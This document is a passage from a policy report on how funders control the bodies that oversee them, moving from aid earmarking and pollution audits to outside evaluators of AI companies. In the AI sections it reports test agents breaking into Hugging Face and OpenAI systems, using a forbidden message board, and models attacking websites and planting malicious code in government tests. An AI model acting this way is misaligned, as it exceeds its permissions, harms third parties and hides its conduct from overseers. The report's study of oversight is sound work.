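Interviewees were most worried about donor influence on the Bank's research. In the 2013 financial year, the United Kingdom paid for almost all the work on the *World Development Report*, the Bank's best-known publication. This led to heated debates on the executive board. A board member from a large donor country told Reinsberg that trust funds paid for half of the Bank's knowledge products, and that this could give donors more influence than their voting shares.

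Staff complained that several donors wanted to approve reports, and one programme manager said donors had wanted to comment on research results before publication. These interviews are evidence that donors tried to influence research, but they do not establish that any donor changed a finding. Some comments may only have corrected mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to compare drafts from before and after donors saw them.

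#### Staff who anticipate what donors want

The interviews also offer some of the best evidence that staff anticipate donors' wishes. Senior managers tended to tell Reinsberg that donors did not interfere once a fund was running, but project staff gave a different account. One programme manager gave the hypothetical example of a committee of Bank staff choosing between projects in Uganda and Panama. If the donors know Uganda better, they will be more critical of the Panama project, so the committee is more likely to choose the Ugandan one.

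In this example no donor asks for anything, and the managers could truthfully say that Bank staff selected the project. Another programme manager said that staff needed to stay on good terms with donors. A study that recorded only what donors asked for and whether they got it would miss this kind of responsiveness.

Donors had more leverage over some programmes than others. The manager of a small programme thought donors had more leverage over a "boutique shop" like the manager's own because established programmes probably had stricter rules. Regional staff who ran projects in particular countries said they refused money that did not fit their plans. Experience also mattered, because Bank staff negotiated each new fund with donor officials.

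Other members noticed this influence and used their formal powers to limit it. The executive board required more disclosure about trust funds. Some middle-income countries and a few donors wanted the board to approve every trust fund, because they feared donors would gain too much influence over countries that received a lot of trust fund money. Members with votes can therefore restrict earmarking, if enough of them want to and will risk losing the money.

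Reinsberg measured what people thought about influence, and those who ran trust funds had reasons to play it down or complain about it. The interviews are also from 2013, when donors had tightened their supervision after the financial crisis. But the differences between types of influence are convincing because donor representatives and Bank staff, despite their different interests, agreed on the main limit, that trust funds could not override the Bank's operating rules.

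### What does this control cost?

Donors that earmark their money usually want more detailed reports on it, and writing them leaves staff less time for projects. In an extreme case cited by Reinsberg and Siauwijaya, the WHO prepared 2,301 interim and 699 final reports for individual donors in 2016, or about eight a day. Staff must also spend time raising money and may keep information from colleagues competing for the same donors.

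Heinzel and colleagues tested whether earmarking makes projects worse. They used evaluations of 7,571 projects that five development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. Evaluators had rated how well the organisation itself did its job on each project, and Heinzel and colleagues put these ratings on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfactory) to 6 (very satisfactory). They then compared projects with at least some earmarked money to projects with none, accounting for differences between countries, sectors and years.

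| Organisation | Projects | Difference in rating for earmarked projects | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 6,246 | −0.07 | Yes |
| African Development Bank | 179 | −0.39 | Yes |
| Asian Development Bank | 832 | −0.03 | No |
| Caribbean Development Bank | 14 | −0.18 | No |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | 251 | +0.20 | No |
| All five | 7,571 | −0.06 | Yes |

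The overall difference is small, equivalent to about one earmarked project in 16 being rated one point lower and the others being unaffected. More than 80% of the projects were from the World Bank, so the combined result mostly reflects that institution. The African Development Bank's difference is much larger, but it comes from only 179 projects.

Cost is a bigger concern. Using data on about 3,100 World Bank projects, Heinzel and colleagues found that the Bank spent around 1.5 times as much each year on supervising an earmarked project as on a comparable core-funded one. Supervision is only one of a project's costs, so the whole project does not necessarily cost 1.5 times as much. Some of the extra supervision may be useful. Heinzel and colleagues suggest that the Bank assigns more staff time to earmarked investment projects to keep their quality from falling.

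Earmarked projects might also perform worse because donors choose some of them for political purposes. To account for this, Heinzel and colleagues relied on donors' preference for certain types of loan. They predicted whether a project was earmarked from the share of earmarked projects among loans of the same type in the same year. The estimated loss in performance then rose to 0.47 points, about seven times the original estimate.

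This larger estimate deserves less trust than the original one. The same method implies that earmarking makes supervision roughly 20 times as expensive. That estimate is only weakly significant, and it is hard to believe. Types of loan probably differ in other ways that affect cost and performance. Heinzel and colleagues adjusted for the average performance and cost of other loans of the same type, but this may not have fully accounted for those differences.

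Their result also disappeared when they looked at project outcomes instead of how well the World Bank had done its own work. This matches the pattern Reinsberg and Siauwijaya found for whole organisations, where an increase of one standard deviation in the earmarked share of funding went with a fall of more than a third of a standard deviation in the quality of planning and management. Both studies, which used different data, found that earmarking makes organisations somewhat harder to run, but neither found clear evidence that people in poor countries get worse projects.

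Averages like these could hide losses in emergencies, when organisations need to change their plans quickly. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya cite research from the COVID-19 pandemic, in which organisations with flexible multi-year funding could move some of their work into health care and hygiene. Their review also suggests that earmarked money can delay the response to a new emergency, because agencies have no flexible funds to begin it.

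How donors take part also seems to matter. Heinzel and colleagues found no loss of performance when donors co-financed a World Bank project without a trust fund, though costs still appeared to rise. Such co-financing involves less administrative work than a trust fund, so that extra work may do more harm than the presence of another donor. Another possible danger, based on Aghion and Tirole's model, is that staff put less effort into finding good projects when they expect to be overruled. This would be hard to see in project ratings, which cover only the projects that staff proposed.

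Donors have political reasons to accept these drawbacks. They can tell their parliaments what a particular contribution paid for, and research cited by Heinzel and colleagues found that the public in donor countries prefers earmarked contributions. Sweden and Belgium have nevertheless adopted policies to limit their own earmarking. A single donor that does this gives up control over its money but shares the benefit of a better-run organisation with every other member.

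UN members tried to solve this problem in 2018 with the Funding Compact, under which donors were to provide more core funding and UN agencies were to become more transparent and efficient. Graham found that the core share of voluntary funding fell after members adopted it. She expects any return to core funding would probably leave the UN with less money overall, because many donors would rather spend their money themselves than let other members decide how to use it.

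## What changes when a regulated firm pays for its own inspector?

A donor that earmarks money for an aid agency usually wants the agency to do that work well, but a factory that pays someone to measure its pollution may want the job done badly. An honest report could bring fines or closure, so the factory gains most from an inspector who finds nothing. An inspector who does what the payer wants can therefore defeat the purpose of the inspection. In this case, the public should want the factory to pay without having control, an arrangement Kirton saw as a source of frustration.

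A firm may have several powers over its inspector:

- paying, which means covering the inspector's costs
- choosing who does the inspection
- dismissing the inspector, or not renewing the contract
- scoping, which means deciding what sites, records and dates the inspector may examine
- silencing, which means blocking, editing or delaying what the inspector publishes.

A firm can have one of these powers without the others. National banks in the United States pay the fees that fund their federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but they do not pick its examiners or decide what those examiners look at. They do have a weak power of dismissal, because a bank can change supervisors by changing its type of licence, as the large mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007. A firm can also pay its inspector nothing and still have most of the other powers, and some AI companies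 are close to this position today.

### Why an auditor might file a false report

An auditor who finds a violation has to weigh the loss of a client against the risk of getting caught in a lie. Let *d* be the probability that the client drops an auditor who reports honestly, and *V* the value of that client's future fees. Let *q* be the probability that somebody detects a false report, and *L* what the auditor then loses. A false report pays if

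*d* × *V* > *q* × *L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is 0.8, *V* is $50,000, *q* is 0.02 and *L* is $200,000. Honesty costs the auditor $40,000 on average and lying costs $4,000, so the auditor lies. If a regulator assigns auditors instead, the client can no longer drop them, so *d* falls to zero and the auditor has no reason to lie. Alternatively, the regulator could let the client keep choosing and re-check more reports. If *q* rises to 0.25, lying costs $50,000 on average, which is more than honesty costs, so the auditor is better off telling the truth.

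### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these remedies comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the regulator. The experiment randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left the other 240 in the old one, under which each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

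Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, higher than plants typically paid. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. Re-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors had wrongly passed about 29% of readings, and the new system cut this to roughly 6%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

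Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The reduction is modest, but it came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of regulatory action once the regulator had accurate readings.

This is strong evidence that the whole package worked, but much weaker evidence about any one part, because random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the re-checks all began together. In the model above, either random assignment or frequent re-checks could have been enough. The experiment therefore does not establish that an inspector must not be paid with the firm's money, or that taking away the firm's choice of inspector would work without re-checks.

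Inspection in Gujarat also had two advantages that AI inspection lacks. A second engineer could measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, and a regulator could close the plant.

### Nuclear operators inspecting each other

US nuclear operators pay dues to their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and their senior executives sit on its board. They set it up in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and rate it. An operator can't switch to a more lenient inspector, and no single operator has much power over INPO.

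The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why nuclear operators would pay for strict inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A serious accident at any plant could lead the public and the government to turn against all of them, so each operator has an interest in how the others behave. INPO tells chief executives how their plants rank in front of their peers. The insurer that the operators jointly own requires INPO membership and uses the ratings in setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reinforces both pressures with its power to shut a plant.

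The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested whether INPO would confront a company that helped pay for it. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect, according to Rees. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its senior management and pressed for the company's board to see it. The company's two top executives soon left. INPO did confront a funder, but its criticism had real consequences only after the government had acted.

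INPO does not publish its plant evaluations. Operators argue that their staff speak more frankly in private, which may be true, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is lenient with any operator. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports on safety incidents from the public because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and in confidence.

After the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators extended this approach to the rest of the world by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. Members again pay the fees, run the governing boards and keep the reviews confidential. WANO has less power to enforce its advice than INPO because no worldwide regulator can close a plant that ignores it. Its members did agree to stricter inspection, with more frequent reviews covering more subjects, including preparation for severe accidents,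 but only after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

### Accounting standards

The IFRS Foundation oversees the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the rules companies in more than 140 jurisdictions use for their accounts, but it does not inspect anyone. It gets its money from governments and levies, companies and accounting firms, and sales of its publications and licences. The companies that follow the rules, and the firms that audit those companies, therefore help pay the people who write the rules.

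Contributors get no vote on the standards. The IASB's members approve them by supermajority, and the Foundation's trustees appoint those members. Since 2009 a Monitoring Board of public authorities, such as securities regulators, has approved the choice of trustees. The standards have legal force only where national or EU law requires companies to use them.

Some companies hoped that a donation would buy influence anyway. In 2001 Paul Volcker, who chaired the trustees, asked the energy company Enron for $500,000 over five years. David Duncan, Enron's lead auditor at Arthur Andersen, wrote in an internal email that an Enron executive wanted to know whether such a commitment would bring "formal or informal access" to the process. US Senate investigators released the email after Enron collapsed. Enron apparently never paid, so the email doesn't show whether a donation would have bought influence.

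The clearest case of successful pressure on the IASB came from the European Commission, which had power over whether the IASB's standards applied in Europe. During the 2008 financial crisis, banks wanted to stop valuing some assets at their falling market prices. The Commission threatened to change the rule for EU companies if the IASB did not. On 13 October the IASB amended its standard without its usual public consultation and let banks backdate the change to 1 July. This pressure had little to do with payment, so denying votes to funders did not protect the IASB from it.

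### METR's investigation of OpenAI

AI developers have similar leverage over the outsiders who examine their models, since nobody can study an unreleased model without the company's permission. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

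OpenAI did not pay for the work, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but it gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000. That is small compared with the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR announced it had raised in the six months to August 2026. If money were all that mattered, OpenAI would have had little influence over METR.

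But OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, as well as how OpenAI had investigated the attack and planned to prevent another. METR could therefore describe what the agents did in some detail, but could not assess how well OpenAI dealt with it.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version contained over 100 direct excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model involved was trained. In return, METR could describe the terms of the investigation and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. METR stated that no redaction had affected its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

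Some of OpenAI's influence was less direct. METR disclosed that it depends on good working relationships with companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators again. It wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. This resembles how World Bank staff anticipated what donors wanted, except that METR was protecting its access rather than its income.

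The arrangement still produced an unflattering report. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. When METR noted gaps in its evidence, OpenAI invited the team back and let them read about 1,300 agent records, up from about 285. This was much better than no investigation, but OpenAI could have refused at any point.

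### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that every leading AI company let outside evaluators work inside it permanently. The evaluators would have "employee-like access", check that the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents, according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026). Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

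AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and other practitioners, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Companies may pay evaluators, but the pay can't depend on the findings. A company that dislikes the findings could still hire a different evaluator next time, whereas plants in Gujarat could no longer choose who inspected them.

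The companies were slower to give up control of publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not describe all its negotiations, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

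Anthropic then accepted better terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover.

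Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, with METR at the top. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without approval but see less. Those at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards, which also gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

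Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It is less clear how this applies to Faculty, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Anthropic's models to business customers. The press reports do not include the fee for Faculty's evaluation or its detailed terms.

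Before the October terms came out, SE Gyges argued that METR could not be a real check because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Gyges also pointed to social ties between METR's staff and AI company employees that might disqualify a financial auditor. In the October agreement, Anthropic gave up most of its power to silence METR, which answers part of this criticism but not the objection that Anthropic can dismiss METR. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have a legal right to be there, while METR needs Anthropic's permission.

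### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. The blogger thezvi details their tasks and limits in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safety controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, testing agreed claims about selected models |
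| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards success at tasks | Narrower than METR proposed; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

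These are useful subjects, but none of the four is there to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and such checks were a central part of Amodei's proposal. Press accounts do not give the fees, if OpenAI pays any.

The assessors also have much less access to staff than an employee does. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

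If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo about a failed safety test, Apollo may publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request them because a finding is unfavourable. Readers may therefore learn of a worrying conclusion but be unable to judge the evidence for it.

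Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these conditions publicly as essential. This right offers protection because a company that hides a lot will at least appear to be hiding something. It works less well when the assessment's scope is narrow, since assessors may not know what they are missing.

Three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation said the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things, according to thezvi. OpenAI had recently fired them, reportedly for sharing information with outside safety collaborators. They have an obvious grievance, but their dismissal could also make other employees more cautious around the new assessors. OpenAI said that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, in a statement to the US broadcaster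 NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio carried.

### The external auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press (2026) described it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord's provisions include internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor.

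The accord gives no clear instructions on how the reviews should work, RBC-Ukraine reported in October, citing Reuters. The word "auditor" may therefore wrongly suggest the set method and legal duties of a financial audit. It is also unclear from public accounts who pays the auditor, whether a company can replace one it dislikes, and who may publish the results.

Both companies have begun to fill these gaps themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as a promise to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and cites it when introducing METR's new role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also said its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. On that reading, the promise could cover both a six-week project whose scope the company agreed in advance and METR's much wider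 access at Anthropic.

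## Who pays for and who controls today's shared AI safety bodies?

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI each deal with a single company, while other bodies study advanced AI on behalf of many governments or companies. These bodies differ in how they are funded and managed, but none can order a developer to hand over a model for testing. They can examine only what developers, and sometimes the US government, allow.

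Today's shared AI safety bodies take three main forms. In a network of national institutes, each government pays for and directs its own institute, and the institutes cooperate on methods. In a panel of experts, governments appoint the members but are not supposed to tell them what to conclude. In a club of developers, the companies that build the models pay for the body and run it.

The table covers the international network, the British institute that coordinates it, and the UN's scientific panel. "Not stated" means that the answer is not in the body's announcements.

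| | International network | UK AI Security Institute | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and how much | Each government pays for its own institute; common budget not stated | The British government, about £66 million a year | The UN, within existing resources, plus Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund; amounts not stated |
| Who appoints members or staff | Each government, for its own institute | The British government | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
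| How it makes decisions | Voting rule not stated | As part of a government department | The panel sets its own procedures; rule for settling disagreements not stated |
| Whether a funder can block publication | Not stated | Not stated | The UN does not review or approve findings; donors' conditions not stated |
| Access to models | Through its members | Voluntary, often before release | No right of access; uses existing research |
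| What it can require of a developer | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### The network of national institutes

US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched the network at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy also signed the founding statement but are not separate members, and US officials announced in September 2024 that no more members would join after Kenya for the time being.

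In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes removed "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. British officials attributed the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but did not say whether any member had asked for the change.

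The announcements of 2025 and 2026 mention no common budget or voting rule, so we cannot calculate a contribution-control gap for the network. A government that dislikes a joint project can presumably keep its own institute out of it, but has no obvious way to stop the other nine from going ahead. As coordinator, the United Kingdom helps shape the scientific work but has no stated authority over the other institutes.

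The network completed its first best practice guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers choosing a test that fits the question, keeping results comparable, logging and debugging tests, and capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A dangerous model could look safe if it failed a hacking test only because the evaluator gave it poor tools or too little time.

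Individual members also published advice alongside it. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone. The French institute advised evaluators with limited time or access to start by identifying which decision their results will inform. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible and withhold only sensitive details, such as test data on weapons or methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. Readers could use Canada's advice as a rough standard for judging the redactions that companies request from their embedded evaluators.

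None of this guidance places a duty on developers, but it could affect them indirectly. If the evaluators they invite adopt the same methods, a company would find it harder to pick a lenient test. The guidance is too new for anyone to know whether this will happen.

### What the British institute can and cannot see

The network gets access to models through its members, and the AI Security Institute has had some of the best access. The institute claims "priority access to top models". The British government allotted it £240 million in 2025, according to the Greek news site Reporter (2026), and it is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund with outside partners that had reached £27 million by February 2026, according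 to the institute.

Developers have made some changes because of what government institutes found. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI wrote that reports from the British institute had led it to improve its safeguards against biological misuse, and that within one business day it had fixed two security flaws the US institute found in ChatGPT Agent. These are OpenAI's own accounts. They concern two national institutes working directly with a company, so they do not show that the network changed anything.

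Britain's AI Security Institute also publishes findings that developers may not like. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people then install. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, put the rate at 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The institute had tested Astra before its release, so OpenAI may have known about the result in time to act, but the institute did not publish it until after the release.

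Some of the institute's disclosures embarrass it. In August 2026 it announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unapproved actions during its tests, including attacking websites and trying to insert malicious code, Reporter wrote. The British government funds the institute and might have preferred silence, but ministers did not use whatever power they have over publication to keep this incident secret.

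#### The American request

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Formally, the request changed only the order of testing, but developers release models quickly, so an institute that has to wait may get no chance to test them before release.

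Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain US organisations. We cannot be sure the request was the reason. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had told a parliamentary committee earlier that month, before the press reported the request, that the institute did not have the model. He added that it still had early access to other leading models, including Astra.

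The United Kingdom had what Kirton thought a funder needs. It pays for the institute, employs the staff and decides what they work on, so the contribution-control gap is zero. But this gave it no control over Anthropic or the US government, which between them decided whether the institute would see the model. The United States had no vote in the institute, but it had power over the companies. In June it had used an export-control directive to compel Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*.

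The episode also showed how little the network binds its members. The United States had asked developers to hold back models from the United Kingdom, even though both countries belong to the network and the United Kingdom was its coordinator.

By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times. American developers can again share models with the institute before release, but they don't have to. The report does not say whether the institute has since received Mythos 5.1.

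### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They write an annual report and shorter briefs on subjects they choose, assessing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI.

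#### Who chose the members

The Assembly appointed the members but had a small part in choosing them. More than 2,600 people applied. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Inquirer and other media that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres then recommended forty people, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Assembly had formal authority over the appointments, while Guterres and his staff had much of the real authority.

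The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the UN, and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while US allies in Europe voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Desmarais (2026). The US representative complained that the panel's selection was not transparent and said that her government would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies". The panel, however, will not set rules or enforce standards, according to the UN's *FAQ*.

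This vote resembles the arrangement in Kirton's footnote. The United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget but has one vote in 193, a gap of about 21.5 percentage points. The panel's secretariat must work within the UN's existing resources, so American dues may help pay for a body that the United States voted against. But the other members could not have given the United States what it wanted without giving up the panel. The United States had made the same kind of demand at UNESCO in 2011 and failed to get its way despite its funding.

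#### Who can influence the findings

Governments have less say over the AI panel's reports than over those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The UN says the AI panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The panel's co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear members' views, but the founding resolution does not oblige the panel to act on those views.

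Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the administration of the UN's AI panel, but richer states opposed any such channel, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The states that pay the most may have expected to be outvoted in any body of member states that oversaw the panel. If so, they preferred a panel that nobody controls to one that the majority controls. Elsewhere, rich states have instead sought weighted votes and earmarks.

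Governments also disagreed about who should run the secretariat. According to Oweke, they did not want to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and hoped to draw on experts from across the UN. The head of that office, Amandeep Gill, now coordinates the secretariat, which also includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The UN says the secretariat supports the scientific work but does not direct it. Even so, its staff could have considerable informal influence, because they organise meetings and prepare papers for forty people who mostly meet online.

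#### Who pays

The founding resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily and requires that these contributions be public. The panel has named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology sector. But Tucker and colleagues pointed out in July 2026 that the panel had not published the amounts, the conditions or how much of the support was in kind. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

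Some of the money may come through the Digital Cooperation Fund, a UN fund that is raising contributions for the panel. Gill also chairs the fund's steering committee. The fund had received $8.58 million by the end of 2025, including $1.08 million from the Netherlands, about $780,000 from Switzerland and $750,000 from Omidyar, according to UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). Donors made these payments before the panel had any members, and the payments cover all of the fund's work, including digital public infrastructure and open-source software, so we can't infer the panel's cost from them.

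The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) lists commitments from twelve donors up to March 2026. Japan and Spain are not among them, so their support must have come later or by another route. The panel is likely to be cheap, since everything the fund had collected since 2023 is roughly a tenth of what the British institute spends in a year.

Tucker and colleagues recommended pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that nobody could link one government's money to a particular report. Research on earmarking partly supports this advice. At the World Bank, some donors who paid for research wanted to comment on the results before publication. However, pooling would not reduce the panel's dependence on developers for evidence.

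#### How the panel depends on developers

The panel has no right to test models, so it relies on published evidence, and developers produce much of the evidence on their own models. In its preliminary report, the panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues objected that the report relied heavily on developers' test scores and on evidence from people close to them, without explaining how it corrected for this. A company could affect the panel's conclusions without paying it anything, by choosing which results to release.

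Companies also have a more direct link, since four of the panel's forty members have their main jobs at large US technology firms, according to Oweke. These four cannot outvote the other 36, but the panel has not explained how it settles disagreements. According to the preliminary report, no member endorses every point in it, but the report does not show who disagreed about what.

#### What the panel has published

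The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on AI governance. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covered seven areas, including AI science, the economy, human rights and child safety. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

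In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Researchers had warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it to. Bengio said in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three were present in this incident. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

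The brief criticized how a leading developer had tested its agents, despite the panel's ties to industry. It appeared about two months after the incident, far faster than the IPCC's cycle of six or seven years, although the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Its effect on OpenAI is unclear, because OpenAI and METR had already published their own investigations in August, and any later change at OpenAI could have resulted from those instead.

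Governments do keep one strong control right, which is to decide whether the panel continues. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at a review in the session that begins in September 2027. The current members serve until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, so they will still be in office during the review. If they want the panel to continue, they have some reason to keep most governments content, even though no government can edit their reports.

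### Developers' own club, and two kinds of report

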